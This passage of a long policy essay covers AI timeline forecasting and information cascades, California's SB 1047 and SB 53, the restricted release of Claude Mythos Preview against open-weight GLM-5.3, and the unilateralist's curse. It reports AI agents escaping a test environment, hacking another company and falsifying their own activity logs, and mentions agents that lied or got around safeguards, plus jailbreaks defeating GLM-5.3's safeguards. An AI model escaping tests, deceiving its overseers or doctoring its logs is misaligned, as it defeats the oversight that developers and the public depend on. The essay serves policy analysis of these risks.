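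Some researchers used the model without accepting its date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. He regards his later forecasts as building on hers.

### How sensible people can copy a mistake

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if all its members reason well. In an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions and stop adding their own evidence. Suppose the members of a community take turns saying whether powerful AI will arrive before or after 2040. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely goes with their own evidence.

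The first person reports what their evidence suggests. The second does too, because if their evidence conflicts with the first answer, the two cancel out and the second person goes with their own. If the first two agree, the third person should give the same answer whatever their own evidence says, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person knows that the third would have agreed in any case, so they learn nothing from that answer and are in the same position as the third. Everyone after that also repeats the first two answers.

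The first two people are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third person starts afresh. If w is the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer, then:

w = 1/9 + (4/9)w

This gives w = 1/5. The size of the group doesn't appear in the equation, so a thousand people are as likely to go wrong as twenty. On average the cascade starts after 3.6 people have spoken, and nobody after that adds any information. If 101 people instead wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

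People can prevent cascades by sharing their evidence as well as their conclusions. If the third person says, "I agree with the others, but my own evidence points the other way," the fourth can take that into account. Publishing reasoning therefore makes a community less prone to cascades, but only if other people read it critically.

### Deference or agreement

Cotra published her reasoning in great detail, along with a spreadsheet that anyone could change, so her readers had much more to go on than the people in the example. In his review of 2022, Alexander replaced her rate for algorithms with the faster one from the image study. But he also changed several other inputs, most of which delayed the date. The median moved to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. When Schneider-Joseph raised his objection four years later, Alexander asked whether everyone had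 simply missed it. If they had, that would suggest they relied on Cotra's reasoning instead of working separately, since people who work separately seldom make the same mistakes.

The former grantee recalled "a lot of deference" to Open Philanthropy in some communities. He thought it came more from the foundation's reputation for good thinking than from its money, and that Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him in much the same way. Another person remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that others would rush into AI without caring about the danger. Their reason was respectable, but the secrecy kept their opinions from correcting the public discussion, as they might have done.

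The best evidence against a cascade is an exercise the philosopher Toby Ord ran in 2017. He asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot when they expected human-level AI, without seeing one another's answers. Eight people's medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. They clearly weren't all repeating one opinion, and the middle date was 18 years earlier than Cotra's. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report did. But Ord ran the exercise three years before the report appeared, so it can't show whether people later moved toward her date.

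To tell deference from agreement based on good reasons, someone would have to record people's estimates and reasons privately, then ask again after a respected member changed their mind without offering new evidence. People who had thought it through themselves would mostly keep their estimates. They should also be able to name the input that would change their view, and to revise their view when that input proved wrong.

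Nobody seems to have done this, and the existing evidence is hard to interpret. Cotra attributed her 2022 revision largely to further thought and conversations rather than to events. She also wrote that she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would have said the opposite. In the 2023 project on AI risk, both camps treated a change of mind among their peers as strong evidence. That is reasonable if those peers know something new, but otherwise it could easily lead to a cascade in which people change their minds only because others have.

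### One group's values, methods and money

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines hopes for a technologically advanced future with an ethics that gives enormous weight to people not yet born. Few people hold those values. Cremer and Kemp thought the approach confuses what might cause human extinction with how bad extinction would be, neglects methods from established fields of risk assessment, and could be used to justify dangerous measures in the name of safety. They wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Cremer added that senior scholars had told them privately that they feared losing funding if they criticized the movement's leading figures.

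Much of the funding came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which paid for Cotra's report, the 2023 project on AI risk and Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment. Cotra later led its grants for technical AI safety. If the money had biased the forecasts, however, we would expect them to resemble the funder's. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky suggested that a foundation can quietly let people know what kind of disagreement it would welcome, and pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy gave the prizes to arguments for later dates and lower risks. But that theory would fit almost any forecast, so it is weak evidence of bias.

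Defenders of the field can reply that specialists in every subject are self-selected. People who fear epidemics become epidemiologists, and nobody dismisses epidemiology for that reason. But students of human extinction depend more on critics who don't share their outlook, because they can't test their ideas against new cases every year, as epidemiologists can with outbreaks.

Defenders can also point out that the community argues in public and examines itself more openly than most professions do. Yudkowsky's complaint drew detailed replies from the people he accused, and some of them conceded points. But public argument mainly exposes errors that some participant is inclined to look for, and people who worry about their funding may keep quiet.

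The field's best defense is its record of early warning. In 2016, when most people considered powerful AI remote, Open Philanthropy was already spending money on the chance that it would arrive by 2036. Cotra also foresaw the growth in computing that drove the progress of the following years. These successes support the community's judgment about technology, but they don't address Cremer and Kemp's complaint about values, which was that a small group was deciding how much risk and sacrifice was acceptable for everyone else. Kent made a similar complaint about the collider reviewers.

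Both insiders and outsiders have biases. Researchers at AI companies know the technology best, but many own shares that gain value when people believe in it, and they see much the same internal results. Sceptics have reputations to protect, and a shared habit of expecting little change led those with good records on short-run questions to underestimate AI together. Sceptics' disapproval can also influence funding. One person who replied to Yudkowsky had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy consulted them. The same person cited a grant report in which the foundation chose the bottom of a range from $0.5 million to $1.5 million for MIRI, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send.

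## California decides how much evidence a law needs

Legislators have to decide whether such disputed forecasts justify regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to prevent AI catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he wanted better evidence. A year later he signed a milder law that makes AI companies disclose how they manage the danger. In November 2026, after AI agents hacked outside companies during tests, he proposed much of what he had vetoed.

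### The bill of 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only the largest models. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it applied to developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spent over $100 million on that computing. The operations threshold was about 300 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The bill also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model.

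The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

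Developers would have had duties before anything went wrong. Before training a model, they had to protect it from theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and withhold it if the risk was "unreasonable". They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

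To decide what was "unreasonable", a court would have looked at the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similar models. The bill set no numerical threshold, so nobody would have had to estimate the probability of extinction to apply it, although legislators had to think critical harm likely enough to be worth guarding against.

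Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the bill would affect very few companies, and that many of these had already promised the White House that they would do similar testing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. The legislature passed the bill by a large margin.

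Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wrote that any solution should draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

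The complaint about size is weak now, because the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That law also applies whether people use a model for risky or basic tasks. It differs from the earlier bill mainly in what developers have to do.

### The experts' report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of AI researchers and other experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They drew on modeling, simulation and the history of other technologies as well as empirical research. This is a broader idea of evidence than the one in the veto message, since a simulation can support a rule about an event that has never happened. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to check (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust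 but Verify*, 2026).

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

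Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could be catastrophically dangerous. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

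| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
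| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, a penalty of 10% of the computing cost would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. But that penalty would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, whereas a company can owe SB 53's penalty just for failing to publish a document.

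SB 53 was stricter as a bill than as a law. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the July 2025 version required annual audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Late amendments also narrowed its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 1047 would have protected any employee who reported a danger, but SB 53's new protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

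New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The original version also barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), but the final version is closer to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

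### The case against using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in the year of the veto. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Inductive estimates rely on how often similar events have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work even for unusual events. Greece's possible exit from the euro, for example, had no precedent in 2015, but forecasters could compare it with other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control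 of it.

Deductive estimates come from a reliable model of how something works. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI. Some forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, have assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. The large error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts.

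That leaves subjective estimates, in which forecasters offer their own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet so that its computers run faster. They argue that a good record on other subjects does not make these estimates credible, just as a good record on elections would not make anyone believe an unexplained prediction that aliens will land next year.

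They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason is that people who choose to work on AI tend to believe it is powerful. Another is that some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will lean toward the top of the range. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because such a rule doesn't inflate the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The best report under the rule is the average, 3.4%, which is far above the middle value of 0.1% but is also the right probability for anyone with those beliefs.

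Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about legitimacy. They write that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This would apply even if the forecasts were accurate. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They don't answer this in the essay, though they promised to argue the point later.

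Their argument also applies less well to California's laws than to the wider debate. An incident that kills 50 people would be 16 million times smaller than the catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. Industrial accidents and terrorist attacks of that size have happened many times, so analysts can count past cases, though they still have to guess how much AI would add to the risk.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean that governments should prepare to adapt to harms they cannot foresee. They want governments to concentrate on how people use AI because they think its risks arise when someone deploys it, not while a company is developing it. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit this view poorly, since companies were still testing the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with tools and a route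 to the internet is already in use, but then a law on deployment would have to cover tests inside AI companies.

### Cotra's reply

Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but she partly agrees with them in *Science and speculation* (May 2026). She compares science with a court. A judge may exclude a rumor about where the defendant was that night, even though it is some evidence, because a system that admitted rumors would convict too many innocent people. Scientists likewise ignore untested arguments, even ones that might well be right. Cotra thinks governments that relaxed these standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI laws.

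She objects that science may be too slow for AI. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and scientists took about 80 more years to reach a consensus. AI changes so quickly that a study can be out of date before anyone acts on it. METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When the researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to be assigned to work without AI.

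California's timetable supports her. SB 53 requires the state to publish summaries of safety incidents starting in January 2027, 27 months after Newsom asked for better evidence. One of the estimates above is that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four and a half months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold over those 27 months.

Arrhenius is less convincing as an example, because Cotra chose him knowing that he was right. A fair test would also count the speculative warnings that came to nothing, which her essay doesn't do. She also doesn't say what a government should do if scientists are still divided when it has to decide. She hopes they will agree sooner than they did about climate change, because there is now so much to study, including thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards. She thinks this could produce a consensus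 strong enough to justify serious technical standards in time, but gives no probability.

### The judgment inside a standard of proof

Cotra's comparison with courts also helps to show whether a government can avoid probabilities by refusing to use them. Suppose a false alarm loses society F and a missed warning loses it M. The break-even probability, at which the two expected losses are equal, is:

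p = F / (F + M)

A criminal court that convicts only when it is 90% sure acts as if a wrongful conviction were nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. In the first section's example, a false alarm does 45 units of harm and a missed warning does 855, so the government should act once it is 5% sure. A legislature that requires as much certainty as that court before it regulates AI therefore implicitly treats a false alarm as much worse than a missed warning.

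Newsom may have doubted that the bill would work, as his point about small models suggests, so his decision doesn't show that he put the danger below a particular number. If the safeguards in the example prevented only a tenth of the loss instead of nine-tenths, the break-even probability would rise from 5% to 45%. Two governors who agreed about the danger could therefore make opposite decisions if they disagreed about how well the safeguards would work. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly pointed out that a government can't work out from a probability of doom how much any policy would reduce it.

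People who refuse to use probabilities thus still judge how likely harm is when they make a decision, but outsiders cannot easily separate that judgment from those about cost and effectiveness. Stating the probability would let people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a published number can mislead more than it informs. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

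A government can avoid much of this trouble by publishing its break-even point and its reasons for placing the danger above or below it. But when experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of that point, as they did in the 2023 project on AI risk, the government still has to choose which experts to believe.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. The idea is sound, since information can be almost as valuable as the safeguards themselves, but the evidence helps only if it arrives before the disaster and somebody can act on it.

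In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said that some wording in its safety framework was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said in Fortune (2026) that the law demands little, because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, provided that it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Disclosure did at least give outsiders a written promise that the company had a legal duty to keep.

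The larger test of the law came that summer, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

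This category arguably fits, because the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, which is arguably not a test designed to elicit deception. The state evidently read the law differently, or did not think the incident showed enough added risk of catastrophe. The law was meant to collect early evidence, but it did not require a report of the first AI cyberattack that any company in the country had disclosed. A definition that requires injuries will miss most early warnings, because most failures injure nobody.

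Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers it allowed to investigate. The researchers had to agree not to examine how well the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state may have learned more from the confidential summaries of internal risks, but the public can't check, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

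A disclosure law is therefore still subject to the evidence dilemma. The legislature had to decide in advance which events were serious enough to report, using the same poor evidence it was trying to improve. A lower threshold would have helped, but it would also have produced more reports about harmless faults.

Events have changed policy faster than the law's own reports have. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, one on organizations that independently check AI systems and one on AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then cited agents that had defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) followed with recommendations including state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development, wider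 incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors.

### What the veto cost and saved

Critics of the veto now say it wasted time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up the state's AI policy by "about two years". Wiener believes the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and its text mostly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and it had no exception for tests. The incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed. But OpenAI would probably still have reported the attack to the attorney general within three days of discovering it.

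It's much less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on dangerous releases did not apply to models in "reasonable evaluation". Its annual audits would have started only in 2026, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. An auditor might have found the weakness that let the agents reach the internet, or might have missed it, as OpenAI did.

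No one has measured what the veto saved, either. If supporters were right that the leading companies already did most of what the bill required, compliance would have been fairly cheap, but many of the requirements would also have been less useful. The exceptions were the audits, the reports and the legal consequences of breaking a promise. The damage so far has been limited. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and the attack fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, say they don't regret it. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, where the United States has no comprehensive AI law.

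Newsom had respectable reasons to hesitate, given what he knew in 2024. Few auditors were qualified to do the work, and a clumsy first law might have been hard to replace. But he asked for empirical evidence while rejecting a bill that would have required developers to keep detailed test records, hire auditors and report failures promptly. He could have told the legislature that he would sign those parts without the ban on releases. Instead, California got weaker reporting rules a year later, in SB 53.

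Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on the new recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature passes them in 2027, California will require outside checks and shutdown plans about three years after Newsom vetoed a bill that contained both.

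## One developer decides for everyone whether to release a model

When several companies can each release a powerful model on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if they all mean well. California's SB 53 requires a company that releases such a model to publish its assessment of the risks, but nobody else has to approve the release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model was too good at hacking to release to the general public. Less than five months later, a Chinese company let anyone download a model with some of the same abilities.

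### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) says Anthropic limited the release because the model might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own products. More than 50 organizations took part, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to make this model generally available but eventually wanted its users "to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

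The company expected other developers to catch up, so it restricted the model to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

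Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate a model they were not allowed to use. A few outsiders could use it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

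In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

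The improvement in finding flaws is harder to measure. In April, 21 well-known organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May, 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access would probably force people to fix flaws much faster. The evidence favors Anthropic's caution, because the clearest improvement was in turning known flaws into attacks.

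### What a head start of a few months is worth

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. On August 14 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making a rival's model look dangerous.

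Epoch AI's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before its August release would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have the same kind of ability as that model without being as good. Government testers reached similar figures for earlier models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a gap of about four months for that model, GLM-5.3's predecessor.

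Withholding one model therefore gains months rather than years, and whether that time helps depends on whom the restriction delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a government agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model or find a substitute, while a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding leaves the defenders further behind. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai similarly wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools, though critics replied that safeguards are hard to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

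Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. Let d be the rate at which the chosen defenders finish protecting their systems, a the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and t the length of the head start. The chance that the defenders finish before attackers have a substitute and before the head start ends is:

d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders win the race if it has no time limit. The second part is the chance that either side finishes within the time allowed. The table assumes that attackers need six months on average to find a substitute.

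| Length of head start | Defenders need 3 months on average | Defenders need 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 42% | 13% |
| 6 months | 63% | 26% |
| No limit | 67% | 33% |

With these invented figures, fast defenders do better in two months than slow ones do with unlimited time. Project Glasswing's reported success is therefore incomplete evidence. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

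Two attempts to model the whole decision gave different results. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 95% of simulations of the Mythos Preview decision. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions about a generic model. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, and keeping permanent control in 18%. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers stay one generation behind during the head start, whereas Commey lets them find a substitute elsewhere and compares more policies. Commey warns that the percentages depend strongly on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities.

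The argument for continuing to withhold a model weakens once people can download something similar. Withholding it then protects only against casual attackers who would not bother to remove the other model's safeguards. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has overtaken the whole question. That goes too far, because the months before GLM-5.3 gave defenders time they would not otherwise have had.

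It is too early to say how much harm open-weight models have done. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that some people called October "Black October" because so many serious flaws came to light that month. Lambert thinks the risks have begun to materialize, but sees reports of overworked security staff as a sign that the system is working. A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first.

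### GPT-2 as a false alarm and a rehearsal

OpenAI had made a similar decision seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released progressively larger versions, then the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models people now use every day, and many have since treated the delay as a false alarm.

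OpenAI could reply that it had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The delay also did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model with few commercial uses. It let the company practice releasing a model in stages and watching for misuse while a mistake would do little damage. Commey calls GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. GPT-2 was also an early sign that withholding a model delays access to it only briefly, because two graduate students published their own version in August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model.

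A rehearsal like the one with GPT-2 has a hidden drawback if it makes people less willing to believe the next warning. OpenAI mostly had to imagine what people might do with that model. Anthropic had much better evidence in 2026, because it could show software makers actual flaws in their products. Judging Mythos Preview by what happened with GPT-2 would ignore that difference.

### The unilateralist's curse

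When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgment of whether the step would do good, the party that most overestimates the benefits decides for all. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced the rabbits, but it took only one. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

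Suppose that a release would be harmful, and that each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases the model is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model. The chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five developers and 79% with fifteen. If the five voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall to 0.9%. These risks arise even though no developer is selfish or biased toward release. Adding developers usually makes their average estimate of the release's value more accurate, but it makes the highest estimate less accurate, and without a vote the developer with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

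The curse is strongest when the harm is small compared with the errors people make in judging it. If the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, and the errors follow a bell curve, each developer has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of five will. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that any of the five will make this mistake is under 1%. This is reassuring about obvious disasters, but less so about AI, where informed people gave probabilities as far apart as 0.12% and 20% for the same catastrophe.

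### The principle of conformity and how to apply it

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which a party acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates. They suggest several ways to do this.

The parties can first discuss the decision and share their data and reasoning. This may settle the matter if one of them has overlooked something. But they may not know who else is facing the same decision, and sharing the evidence may spread dangerous knowledge. Discussion also often fails to produce agreement, as it did after eight weeks in the 2023 project on AI risk.

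A developer that can't consult the others can still allow for their judgments. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the value of the goods, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. Similarly, a developer that is about to release a model should suppose that all the others have considered doing so and decided against it, and then ask whether it still trusts its own judgment. In the paper's example, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefit. With two, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the standard deviation of their errors, and with four, at least one standard deviation.

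The parties can also keep their opinions but let someone else decide, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow the law, hold a vote, or act only if they expect a majority would agree. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, lowers the chance of a harmful release in the example above from 41% to 10%, because only one person's error matters. But national law may just move the problem, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest; an American ban on releasing models like Mythos Preview, for example, would not have bound Z.ai.

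An obvious objection is that many people who defied the majority turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. Their second point is convincing, but it means that choosing who votes matters as much as holding the vote.

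### Shared mistakes and shared profits

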